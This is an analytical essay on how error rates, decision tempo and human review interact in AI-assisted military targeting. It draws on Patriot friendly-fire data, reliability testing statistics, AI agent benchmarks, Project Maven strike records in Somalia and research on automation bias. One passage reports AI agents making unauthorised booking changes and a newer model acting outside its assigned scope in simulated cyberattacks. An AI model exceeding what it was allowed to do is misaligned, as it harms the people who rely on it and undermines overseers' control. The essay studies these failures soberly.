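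A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, examined how many chances Patriot units had to misidentify a friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights, and about 60 Patriot units were in the field. If every unit had seen every flight once, there would have been about 2.5 million chances. The task force put the possible observations "in the millions" and concluded that even failures of very low probability could lead to shootdowns.

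Two mistakes in 2.5 million chances is less than one in a million. The true rate per chance must have been higher, because a unit can't see aircraft beyond the range of its radar, but it was probably still very low. The rate per flight was about one in 20,000. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put the rate per engagement at 18% and called it unacceptable. That figure matches two friendly aircraft in eleven engagements, with the other nine against Iraqi missiles. A developer could therefore have described the system as almost perfect at recognising friendly aircraft, even though 18% of its engagements were against its own side.

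Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none of them caused any damage or deaths. The task force counted eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. The operating procedure was largely automatic, and the Army had trained crews to trust the software. The task force considered this approach suitable for heavy missile attacks. But this war involved only nine missile engagements in 30 days, with more than 4,000 friendly flights for each one, so crews were in effect using procedures meant for a high base rate of missiles when the actual rate was very low.

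The task force warned that each incident involved a complex chain of events and that there was often too little data to establish exact causes, but it identified several weaknesses. The electronic system that aircraft use to identify themselves as friendly performed very poorly. Links between Patriot and other air-defence systems were weak enough that a battery could be "very much alone". The crews' training had also narrowed. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had lost some of the skills they needed to keep track of everything in the air because of 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles.

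Most of the task force's proposed remedies would give crews better information, for example by repairing the identification system and connecting Patriot to other sensors. This reduces false alarms without adding misses. The task force also asked for safe return corridors for aircraft and more control by operators. Operator control adds a check but can slow the response to an incoming missile. Britain, an ally, did not retaliate for the loss of its Tornado, but a neutral or hostile state might have.

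### What a test without failures can show

Testing could in principle reveal a high crisis error rate before a war does. If a system's true error rate is p, its chance of passing n independent trials without an error is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. After 3,000 trials without an error, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.1%, and no test of that length can support a stronger claim at that confidence level.

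*Driving to Safety*, a report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applies this calculation to self-driving cars. The United States has 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night. Estimating their death rate to within 20% would take the same fleet about 400 years. Kalra and Paddock add that as the cars improve, their safety becomes harder to measure because failures become rarer.

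Speed adds to the difficulty. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center studied programs such as flight controls. They apply the earlier formula for the chance of at least one error, where N is the number of inputs per hour times the number of hours. If such a program handles ten inputs a second and may fail on only one in a billion ten-hour flights, its error rate per input must be below about 3 in a quadrillion (10^15). Testing one copy in real time would take over a million years on average to produce the first failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years.

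If each test takes a tenth of a second, testing time grows in proportion to the number of inputs the program handles per hour. A program that received one input a day would need 1.3 years of testing, and one that received an input every hour would need 32. Butler and Finelli consider even these figures optimistic, because slower systems usually take longer to process each input and someone also has to check each answer. A faster system therefore needs more tests to show that it has reached its required error rate.

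Nobody expects target recognition to fail only once in a billion flights, and more modest claims about its reliability can be tested. In the earlier comparison, a system making 2,000 decisions a day, each checked once, needed an error rate of 0.02% to match the staff. Showing that would take 15,000 trials without an error, about a week of the system's output. If a reviewer needed two minutes to establish the right answer in each case, the test would take 500 hours of work, which a large organisation could easily provide.

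However, such a test measures the average error rate. If testers draw 3,000 cases at random from everyday work, and crises make up 0.1% of that work, most samples will contain only a few crises or none. A system that got every routine case right and every crisis wrong would have an average error rate of 0.1%, and it would still pass with no errors about one time in twenty. If it got 10% of crises wrong, it would pass about three times in four.

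Testers can avoid this by collecting or simulating crises on purpose. With 300 crisis trials and no errors, they could claim an error rate in crises below 1%, while random sampling would take about 300,000 cases to include that many crises. But the 3/n rule holds only for independent trials and for conditions like those tested. Three hundred variations on ten scenarios may provide little more evidence than ten independent trials. The scenarios also reflect what their writers expect a crisis to look like, and an opponent has good reason to do something else. Littlewood, a specialist in software reliability at City University in London, concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability people can justify scientifically are "relatively modest".

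### Measurements of current AI agents

The AI systems now entering military staffs are mostly large language models, and their performance is better documented on civilian work. Some of this evidence concerns *agents*, programs in which a language model carries out a task in several steps with tools such as a web browser or a database. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) compared 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran every task five times, using one set of tasks for general assistants and another that simulates airline customer service. Accuracy rose much more than reliability, which improved only slightly overall, with moderate gains on the customer-service tasks and almost none on the general ones.

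Their measure of consistency shows why accuracy alone is an incomplete guide. If an agent succeeds on a share q of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is (2q − 1)². An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds three times out of five scores 0.04. Consistency stayed low across all the models, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones. If two agents are equally accurate but only one always fails on the same kind of case, commanders can keep that kind of case away from it, while they have to check everything the less predictable agent does.

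Reviewers could save effort if they could use an agent's confidence to choose which answers to check. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models are better *calibrated*, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are closer to being right 80% of the time. But on the general tasks, the models had not become noticeably better at reporting more confidence in correct answers than in wrong ones, and some of the newest had become worse. Even perfect calibration may not help reviewers decide what to check, because an agent that is right 80% of the time can achieve it by reporting 80% confidence in every answer.

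The newest models did better on safety. They broke the rules of the customer-service task, for example by making unauthorised changes to a booking, much less often than earlier models, and most violations were not severe. Rabanser and colleagues still left safety out of their overall reliability score, because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1%. Their test is also too small to measure an event that rare. It uses only 26 customer-service tasks, because 24 of the original 50 contained errors such as wrong answer keys. Each task was run five times, giving 130 runs. Even if every run were independent and none contained a severe violation, the true rate of severe violations could still be above 2%.

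In September 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that, in simulated cyberattacks, a newer, more capable model acted outside its assigned scope more often than an older one. Customer service and cyberattacks are such different tasks that both findings may be right, so a low violation rate in one is weak evidence about the other.

The best-known measure of AI progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's *50% time horizon* as the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the length at which it is expected to succeed 80% of the time. METR estimated a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude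 Mythos* gives the 95% confidence interval as 8.5 to 55 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its tasks are too short to test longer horizons.

The length of task an AI model can complete, called its time horizon, falls sharply as the required success rate rises. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) puts Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, and its figures imply an 80% horizon of a little over one hour. Extending the same curve to a 99% success rate would give a horizon of well under a minute. That number is an extrapolation, and the curve is least trustworthy there because models occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy, and those few failures bend the whole curve. Other reasonable curves double the 80% horizon of recent models. METR also mentions research suggesting that people fail trivial tasks at a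 rate of 1 in 200 to 1 in 100.

METR does not report a 99% horizon. To measure one, it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. It expects horizons at high reliability to grow at a similar pace to the ones it measures. If that is right, reliability is improving quickly from a low starting point, but the test cannot yet measure the success rates that a targeting staff would care about.

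METR's tasks also have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an account by MIT Technology Review, reports that the rapid gains continued but models remained weaker on work that requires judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One explanation is that reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards successful attempts, works best where a program can check success. Programs can rarely check judgements about an opponent's intentions.

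Work outside the laboratory is harder still. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology commentator Ramez Naam uses OpenAI's own figures to argue that the length of the real research tasks its models complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. Naam is arguing against forecasts of very rapid progress and chooses his comparisons accordingly, but he makes a fair point that tests a computer can mark tend to leave out the messy parts of a job, which make up nearly all of the work in a crisis.

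### Whether better systems gain most on hard cases

Crisis errors may also fall as routine ones do. A more capable system might improve most on the hard cases, and there is an arithmetical reason to expect this eventually. In the example at the start, once routine errors have fallen tenfold, half of the remaining errors happen in crises. Eliminating all the remaining routine errors would then only halve the average error rate, so developers who want to lower it further would have to reduce errors in crises.

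METR's data give some support to this. Its note lists six publicly available tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 failed at least half the time. The next version, Opus 4.6, succeeded on five of them in more than 80% of attempts, and it never failed on three of those five. Opus 4.5 had failed two of the five every time.

But these tasks are hard in the sense that they take a person a long time, while a crisis may be hard because the evidence is thin, the situation is new or somebody is trying to deceive the system. The list also leaves out tasks that Opus 4.5 always completed, so it could not show whether the newer model did worse on any of them. Six tasks are also very few, and METR suspects that the case mostly shows how much a few tasks can move a result. Without the public tasks, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon drops from about 12 hours to just over 7.

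Supporters of automation can also point out that people make rare, serious errors, since fear and fatigue are probably at their worst in a crisis. A system that gets 10% of crisis decisions wrong would be an improvement on a crew that gets 20% wrong. This argument is sound if it compares the system with the crew's performance in crises, but few people have crisis data for either. Stanislav Petrov's correct judgement in 1983 and the misread cargo manifest of 2026 are each a single case.

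To settle the question, researchers would need separate error rates for crises and routine work, with false alarms and misses counted separately at the thresholds crews use. They would have to define which cases count as crises before seeing the results, because afterwards it is tempting to classify every failure as an unusual situation. They should test successive versions of the system and human crews on the same cases. If a new version halved the crisis error rate from 10% to 5%, they would need about 435 independent cases per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

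Finding several hundred realistic and independent crises is the hard part. Famous incidents make poor test material for language models, because their outcomes are probably in the models' training data. Exercises and near misses that never became public would be better, and armed forces hold records of both. The Defense Science Board noted that the identification system that failed in Iraq had already performed badly in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

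## How many more decisions faster systems make

Even with a reliable error rate for crises, analysts would need to know how many decisions a system makes to estimate how many errors it makes. Armed forces rarely publish that number. Most published figures are counts of targets, strikes or video feeds, without much of the information needed to convert them into numbers of decisions.

### Deciding faster and deciding more often

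If a commander has a fixed list of 200 depots and bridges to attack, a staff that approves ten a day finishes the list in 20 days, and software that approves 100 a day finishes it in two. If both choose the wrong target 2% of the time, both make four errors on average. The software's speed matters only because each wrong decision takes effect sooner, which leaves less time to catch it.

But the list may grow. If the software spends the other 18 days finding and approving new targets at the same pace, it makes 2,000 decisions and 40 errors. It would then need an error rate of 0.2% to match the staff's error total. So the effect of a tenfold increase in speed on the number of errors depends on whether the system does the same work sooner or does more work.

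Better detection alone can add targets. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha, with help from Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that applies AI to drone footage and other intelligence. Namir Shabibi describes the raid in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), an article for The Intercept. Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men died and a third, Barakat, lost his right arm. Barakat said they had been driving home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim of harm, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review.

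The software correctly detected a vehicle, but without that detection nobody would have had to decide whether the vehicle was hostile. A system that misses fewer objects therefore creates more decisions for the people who act on its output, and those decisions have their own error rate.

### What the published counts leave out

Arab News reports that Israeli analysts produced about 50 targets a year before they used machine-learning systems such as Lavender, and up to 100 a day with them. It gives no source for either number, and the daily figure may be a peak. If analysts had produced 100 targets a day for a whole year, the total would be 36,500, or 730 times as many as before. If they had kept up that rate for only 30 days, the total would be 3,000, or 60 times as many.

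Offsetting even the lower multiple would require a very large gain in accuracy. Suppose 10% of the original 50 targets were wrong, or five a year. With 3,000 targets, the error rate would have to fall to about 0.17% to keep errors at five. Neither figure shows how many of the targets the air force struck, how many were wrong, or whether the earlier 50 came from a year of war or of relative quiet. The last point matters because an army at war would look for more targets with or without software.

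Yuriy Myronenko, Ukraine's former deputy defence minister, told the BBC that AI analysed more than 50,000 front-line video streams a month, according to Arab News. This is a count of inputs, many of which presumably contained no target, while others may have shown the same vehicle several times.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the US campaign against Iran in 2026, said that AI tools cut processes from hours or days to seconds. This doesn't show whether his staff made the same decisions sooner or made more of them. He also said that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 doubted that human approval is enough to keep people in control.

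### Project Maven in Somalia

The most detailed public comparison of strikes before and after an AI system arrived comes from Somalia, where US forces have long attacked the armed group al-Shabab. The system, Maven, reached a base there in December 2017. Shabibi's article *Maven's dawn* compares the two years before that date with the two years after it. It uses the records of its publisher, Airwars, a British organisation that tracks civilian harm from air strikes. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures. The table adds deaths per strike and the ratios.

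| | Two years before | Two years after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 | 3.2 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 | about 1.4 |

Most of the additional deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 came from a higher rate of deaths per strike, but the evidence for that rise is statistically weak. The share went from one in seven of 64 strikes (about 9) to one in five of 153 (about 31). If the true share had stayed the same, a gap this large would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

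Shabibi does not claim that Maven caused the rise, and the timing suggests that policy caused much of it. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened the rules for strikes there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes. Amnesty International (2019) found that the annual rate of US strikes had tripled since April 2017, eight months before Maven reached Somalia.

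Space Daily's *Civilian deaths mount as US drone strikes in Somalia escalate* gives Amnesty's counts of US strikes, which allow a rough check on whether the pace rose with Maven. US forces carried out 34 strikes in the nine months or so of 2017 after Trump's declaration, and 47 in 2018. Both are just under four a month, so the pace hardly changed in Maven's first year. It then jumped to 12 a month, with 24 strikes in the first two months of 2019. Software that took a year to become useful could explain the jump, but so could another change in policy or in the fighting.

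Later presidencies also suggest that political choices have a large effect on the number of strikes. The Nation's *Trump’s Killing Spree in Somalia* counts 48 strikes in Obama's eight years, 219 in Trump's first term, 51 in Biden's four years, and at least 190 in less than a year and a half of Trump's second term. The Pentagon had AI programmes throughout Biden's term, but strikes in Somalia fell by about three quarters.

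Civilian deaths are also an imperfect measure of errors. Commanders sometimes order strikes that they expect to kill civilians, which may be wrong in other ways but is not misidentification. The count is disputed too. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command had accepted responsibility for only two civilian casualties from hundreds of air strikes and raids over more than a decade. Yet the command's internal documents listed allegations that American and allied attacks had killed or wounded at least 18 civilians in the first half of 2019.

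Nobody has shown that the error rate fell in Somalia. Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, which Shabibi cites, puts the first models' detection accuracy below 30%, and sometimes below 10%, in new terrain with uncertain conditions. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, since the developers had trained the models on drone footage from there. But if the software was poor, the Somali record can't show whether a large gain in accuracy would have made up for more strikes. To find out, researchers would need to know which strikes used AI, and the Pentagon rarely discloses this.

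### A company that asked for twice the output

Software development has cleaner data because developers record every change. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows a company that used AI tools under a mandate to double output. Developers there submit each change as a *pull request*, which colleagues can review before it becomes part of the shared code. They can undo a faulty or unwanted change with another pull request, called a *revert*.

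By April 2026 the company's number of pull requests had risen to 1.8 times its earlier level, and the number of reverts per developer to 1.4 times. Reverts fell by about 22% as a share of all requests, but their total rose by 40%. The share would have had to fall by 44% to keep the total constant.

Reverts reflect only the faults that somebody noticed, and people were checking less often. The share of requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while automated reviews became much more common. Changes also got larger. After the mandate, a typical AI-written request changed 66 lines, compared with 41 for the others, so the number of requests understates the amount of new code. The parallel with war is limited because a company can usually undo a bad change easily. But the mandate came from managers who wanted more output, much as the number of strikes in Somalia followed decisions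 in Washington.

### Why accuracy gets spent on speed

When an activity becomes safer, people often take more risk, an effect economists call *risk compensation*. Drivers who wear seatbelts may drive faster. The effect usually reduces the benefit of a safety measure without cancelling it. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues similarly that better AI object detection makes surveillance more capable, which creates more opportunities for harm.

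A simple model shows how a lower error rate could lead a commander to approve more strikes. Suppose the commander judges that a wrong strike does 100 units of harm, and approves a strike only if its military value exceeds the expected harm from error. At an error rate of 2%, the expected harm is 2 units, so the commander rejects a target worth 1 unit. At 0.2%, the expected harm is 0.2 units, so the commander approves the same target. The commander is no more reckless than before, but approves more strikes because more targets pass the same test.

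How much longer depends on how many low-value targets there are. If N grows in proportion to 1/p^g, where g measures how strongly the list responds to accuracy, the expected number of errors, Np, changes in proportion to p^(1−g). For a tenfold fall in the error rate, this gives:

| Response g | Decisions | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed list) | unchanged | one tenth |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as many | about a third |
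| 1 | 10 times as many | unchanged |
| 1.5 | 32 times as many | 3.2 times as many |

Nobody has measured g for any armed force. The software company's example can't be used to estimate it either, because managers ordered the extra output and would probably have wanted it without any gain in reliability. Automation also reduces the staff time each decision takes, which adds decisions even when accuracy stays the same.

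Competition makes the effect stronger. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a model by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova and colleagues in which competitors choose between safety and performance. At any state of knowledge, a developer can build a more capable system only by accepting a higher risk of disaster. A safety breakthrough lowers the risk at every level of performance, which would make everyone safer if nobody changed their behaviour. But it also makes a riskier, more capable system worth building, and a developer who declines to build it may lose to one who does build it. In the model, this can cancel the whole safety benefit. Total risk can even rise, but only under restrictive assumptions that the web app's developers think are unlikely to hold in practice.

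The result changes when competitors have reached a *performance boundary*, a point beyond which more performance is prohibitively expensive. They then cannot trade the safety gain for more performance, so risk falls. Oddly, this means safety research helps most when developers were not being careful, because they had already pushed performance as far as it would go. In a reply to the essay *Notes on risk compensation*, a reader likewise argues that there is no compensation when nobody is holding back for the sake of safety.

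Armed forces sometimes hold back, as they did under the near-certainty rule in Somalia and as a ship's captain does by leaving the automatic mode off near civilian air routes. A more accurate system gives commanders a reason to relax such rules, and in the model, small gains in accuracy seem the most likely to be lost this way.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models a related trade-off between safety and performance. Safety equals A × X^α × P^(−θ), where X is the amount of resources spent on safety, P is performance, A and α describe how productive the spending is, and θ determines how much safety falls as performance rises. If θ is 0.5, a system with four times the performance is half as safe unless somebody spends more on safety. The paper calls this extra cost a "safety tax". However, it considers performance that comes from investment and leaves out performance that comes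 from how people choose to use a technology. Tempo depends on both, since a staff can use the same software to check ten targets thoroughly or to approve 100.

### Keeping up with a faster opponent

Much of the military value of speed comes from being faster than the opponent. An artillery unit that fires first may destroy the opposing unit before it can fire back. If both sides double their tempo, neither gains an advantage, but both make more decisions in the same time. Cooper justified the use of AI by saying it let commanders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Smarter and faster are separate goals, and his statement doesn't show which one a staff would favor if it had to give up some of the other.

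Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 also puts a higher tempo among the Pentagon's stated priorities. Stated aims are weaker evidence than a record of what staffs did with more accurate software, but they make it less likely that commanders will use most of the gain for slower, more careful work.

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models this pressure between two states. In each round, a state can deploy a risky technology, deploy a safer but less capable version, or wait until it understands the technology better. A disaster harms both states. In the model, *enmity*, which is how badly each state wants to keep the other from winning, either increases the risk of disaster or leaves it unchanged. A state slightly behind a bitter enemy is especially dangerous because it can still win, but only by cutting corners on safety, while a state far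 behind tends to give up.

Their Cold War example is President Eisenhower's decision to give American commanders in Europe the authority to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded, so that a breakdown in communications could not delay the response. He knew that this raised the risk of "something foolish down the chain of command". Letting lower-ranking officers approve strikes in Somalia also traded control for speed, with far smaller stakes.

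A state can feel this pressure just by believing that its opponent is faster. *Information Hazards in AI Races* describes earlier work in which a state that overestimates its rival invests too much in capability, and the risk is higher than if both knew the truth. A rival's tempo seems easy to overestimate because armed forces advertise how fast their systems are, while outsiders see little of the delays that staffs still impose.

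Stafford and colleagues also find that safety improvements are more likely to reduce total risk when enmity is high. Bitter enemies already deploy dangerous systems, so they have less room to become more reckless when safety improves. Moderately hostile states may still be showing restraint that they could give up as systems become safer.

### The case for deciding faster

Supporters of faster systems can argue that they may shorten wars. A system that makes ten times as many decisions a day with a fifth of the error rate makes twice as many errors a day, but fewer in total if the war lasts less than half as long. Wars also kill people through hunger, disease and ordinary combat, and each additional week gives other states another chance to be drawn in. A shorter war could therefore be safer even if it involved more targeting errors.

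This argument is reasonable, but it depends on what ends wars. Destroying a fixed list of targets sooner does not force the other side to settle, and a military staff that runs out of targets can look for more. Israel's forces have reportedly used several AI targeting systems over three years of war in Gaza. Nobody knows how long that war would have lasted without them, but fast target production did not end it quickly.

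Accurate systems may also need fewer strikes. If each strike hits the right target with probability q, and the attacker can identify and repeat failed strikes, each target takes an average of 1/q strikes. With 100 targets and q at 50%, the attacker needs an average of 200 strikes, of which 100 fail. If q rises to 80%, the attacker needs 125, of which 25 fail. The error rate falls 2.5-fold, from 50% to 20%, but the number of errors falls fourfold because there are also fewer repeats. A spokesperson for Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System, told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology is critical to protecting civilians. Shabibi found no evidence that Maven reduced harm in Somalia. The argument about repeats assumes a fixed list of targets, but the number of targets in Somalia could grow, so this finding doesn't refute it.

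Supporters can also point out that decision speed often doesn't limit the pace of a war. An air force with enough aircraft and bombs for 40 strikes a day can't carry out 100, however quickly software proposes targets. The extra proposals might help if the staff uses them to choose the 40 with the strongest evidence. This is another example of the performance boundary, near which gains in accuracy should mostly turn into fewer errors.

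Nuclear warning is the clearest case. A ballistic missile's flight time doesn't depend on how quickly the defender decides, so there is little reason to respond before the incoming missiles make it necessary. Some early steps, such as getting bombers off the ground, are useful but reversible. Faster analysis therefore leaves more time for checks. With Barrett and colleagues' average of 3.5 minutes to recognise a false alarm, software that saved seven minutes elsewhere in the process would cut the share of false alarms still unresolved at the deadline to about a seventh of what it was. More sensors and better software to combine their data could also prevent some false alarms from reaching an officer.

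The incentive to decide faster is strongest where weapons take almost no time to act, as in cyber operations, jamming and short-range missile defence. These may be only a small part of a war, but they can affect the rest. A fast exchange of cyberattacks could accidentally disable part of a country's nuclear warning network, and that country might mistake the damage for the start of a first strike.

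## What human reviewers catch when systems get faster and more accurate

Suppose a system's error rate falls from 2% to 1%, while the share of errors its human reviewer catches falls from 90% to 80%. Before the change, the reviewer missed 10% of the errors, so 0.2% of all decisions were uncorrected errors. Afterwards, the reviewer misses 20% of half as many errors, so uncorrected errors are still 0.2% of all decisions.

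When a reviewer's catch rate falls from 90% to 80%, the share of errors that gets through doubles, which cancels a halving of the system's error rate. A drop of a given size matters more for better reviewers. A fall from 99% to 98% also doubles the share that gets through, while a fall from 50% to 40% raises it by only a fifth. The effect is stronger with several checks, because if two independent checks both fall from 90% to 80%, the share that gets through rises from 1% to 4%, and the error rate has to fall to a quarter of its original level to compensate.

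In the earlier comparison, where each check caught 80% of errors, the automated system needed three checks to do better than the staff. If each of the three caught less than about 73%, the staff would do better. Speed can lower the catch rate because reviewers have less time. Accuracy can lower it too, because people who almost never see an error find it hard to keep looking for one.

### Less time to find a fault

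Engineers who assess the safety of nuclear power plants need to know how likely a control-room crew is to diagnose a problem before it is too late to act. Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis* (1983), which sets out a method called THERP, includes a curve showing the probability that a crew has still not diagnosed a single abnormal event a given number of minutes after the first clear sign of trouble.

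| Minutes available | Chance that the crew has not found the fault |
|---|---|
| 1 | almost certain |
| 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 20 | 1 in 100 |
| 30 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 60 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,500 (about a day) | 1 in 100,000 |

Between 10 and 30 minutes, every additional 10 minutes divides the misses by ten. Over that range, the curve has the same form as the fixed-deadline formula, with an average of about 4.3 minutes to find the fault. Barrett and colleagues' most likely value for the time needed to recognise a false missile alarm was similar, at 3.5 minutes.

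If a faster conflict cuts the time for review from 20 minutes to 10, reviewers miss ten times as many errors, so the system's error rate has to fall tenfold to compensate, and further if the number of decisions also rises. Cutting the time from a day to an hour also multiplies the misses by ten, although it removes 23 hours instead of 10 minutes. The same cut in review time therefore increases misses much less in planning that takes days than in air defence, where the whole process may already be so short that each lost minute sharply increases them.

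Swain and Guttmann based these numbers largely on expert judgement and put the uncertainty at a factor of ten or more in either direction. They also had in mind a crew alerted by alarms. No alarm sounds when a chatbot misreads a cargo manifest, so a reviewer has to suspect a fault before looking for it, and the curve therefore probably overstates how well people review AI output. But checking whether a photograph shows a truck takes less time than diagnosing a reactor fault, so the steepness of the curve is a better guide than the exact minutes.

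### Errors that reviewers seldom see

Reviewers with plenty of time can still miss errors because errors are rare. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect* and have studied it mostly with visual searches, in which people look for a target in a series of pictures. Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when half of the pictures contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

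For a reviewer, the target is a wrong decision, so these figures imply that reviewers catch 93% of errors when errors are common and 70% when they are rare. Greater accuracy still reduces the number of errors that go uncorrected. Among 1,000 pictures, people would miss 35 targets in the first condition and 3 in the second. Targets became 50 times rarer, but missed targets became only about 12 times rarer. A system that improved this much could make about 12 times as many decisions before its uncorrected errors returned to their old level. With a constant catch rate, it could make 50 times as many.

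A smooth curve through Wolfe and colleagues' two results implies that the miss rate rises about 2.4-fold for every tenfold fall in frequency. In the earlier comparison, the system errs a tenth as often as the staff, so the catch rate of each of its checks would fall from 80% to about 53%. With three checks, 0.42 errors a day would then get through instead of 0.032. That is about five times as many as the staff let through, and the system would need six checks to beat the staff. This calculation rests on only two data points, which come from pictures rather than intelligence reports, but it shows how much a plausible fall in c can change the result.

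Trained radiologists and airport screeners also show the effect, according to studies cited in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, which describes it as stubborn. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that radiologists miss up to 30% of their targets and baggage screeners up to 95%. Rarity is only one possible reason for these rates. In North American breast screening, only three or four women in 1,000 have cancer. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* adds that screeners can look at an image for as long as they like before moving on, as can an analyst reading a report on a screen.

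Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to improve the search for rare targets. Making people respond more slowly did not help, and neither did having two people search together. These results weaken the case for giving reviewers more time or requiring a second signature. The only change that worked was inserting short bursts of trials in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right, but it also made them report more targets that were not there. People may therefore miss rare targets partly because they come to demand stronger evidence before they object, much as a classifier with a higher threshold raises fewer alarms.

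Lapses in attention may also explain some of what reviewers miss. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most of the missed rare targets to mind wandering. If they are right, shorter shifts might help more than longer reviews.

In a crisis, a system's errors may become much more common, which should eventually make reviewers better at catching them. But reviewers go into the crisis with habits from months of routine work, and they may not learn which of their first judgements were wrong until the crisis is over.

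### What automation does to the person who watches it

The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the broader problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a task because they regard people as unreliable, but they leave people the parts they don't know how to automate, which are usually the hardest. They also ask people to watch for rare failures, which people do badly. Operators who no longer do the work by hand lose skills they need when the machine fails, as Patriot officers did to some extent before 2003.

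Bainbridge also pointed out that if designers give a decision to a computer because it can weigh more information faster than a person can, a person can't check the decision in the same time. At best, the person can judge whether the answer looks acceptable. A wrong answer that looks acceptable will pass, and language models often make this kind of mistake.

Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) tested part of this argument in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. More automation generally improved performance and reduced workload as long as it worked. When it failed, people who had relied on more of it coped worse and understood the situation less well. The loss was greatest when the automation went beyond collecting and interpreting information to choosing what to do. A system that shows a commander where vehicles are should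 therefore be easier to recover from when it fails than one that recommends which vehicle to hit, even if the two are equally accurate. The sample is small and the experiments mostly used simulated tasks, but the results match what Bainbridge expected.

Reliability can make people check less. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. In these errors, a person either acts on wrong advice or fails to act because the system raised no alert. The second kind is harder to study because there is nothing on the screen to accept or reject, and it matters most when a system has overlooked a school next to a target.

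In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its mistakes after it was taken away, and their errors did not decrease over the following trials. Staff who switch off a faulty tool may therefore not regain their independent judgement at once.

### Experiments on identifying enemies

Several recent experiments have tested how people use advice about whom to attack. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) showed pictures of aircraft to about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to say whether each aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then saw a recommendation attributed to either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could change their answer. The recommendations were right or wrong at random, and in some rounds participants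 got none.

When they had advice, participants changed 23% of their answers. They changed somewhat more in the harder rounds, but those rounds both gave them less time and hid more of the aircraft, so the experiment can't separate time pressure from poor evidence. Among people who received AI advice, those who knew least about AI changed about 20% of their answers, those who knew a moderate amount changed 25%, and those who knew most changed 16%. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as overconfidence among people who have learned a little. A changed answer may be a correction or a new mistake, so a low rate of changes could come from good judgement or stubbornness.

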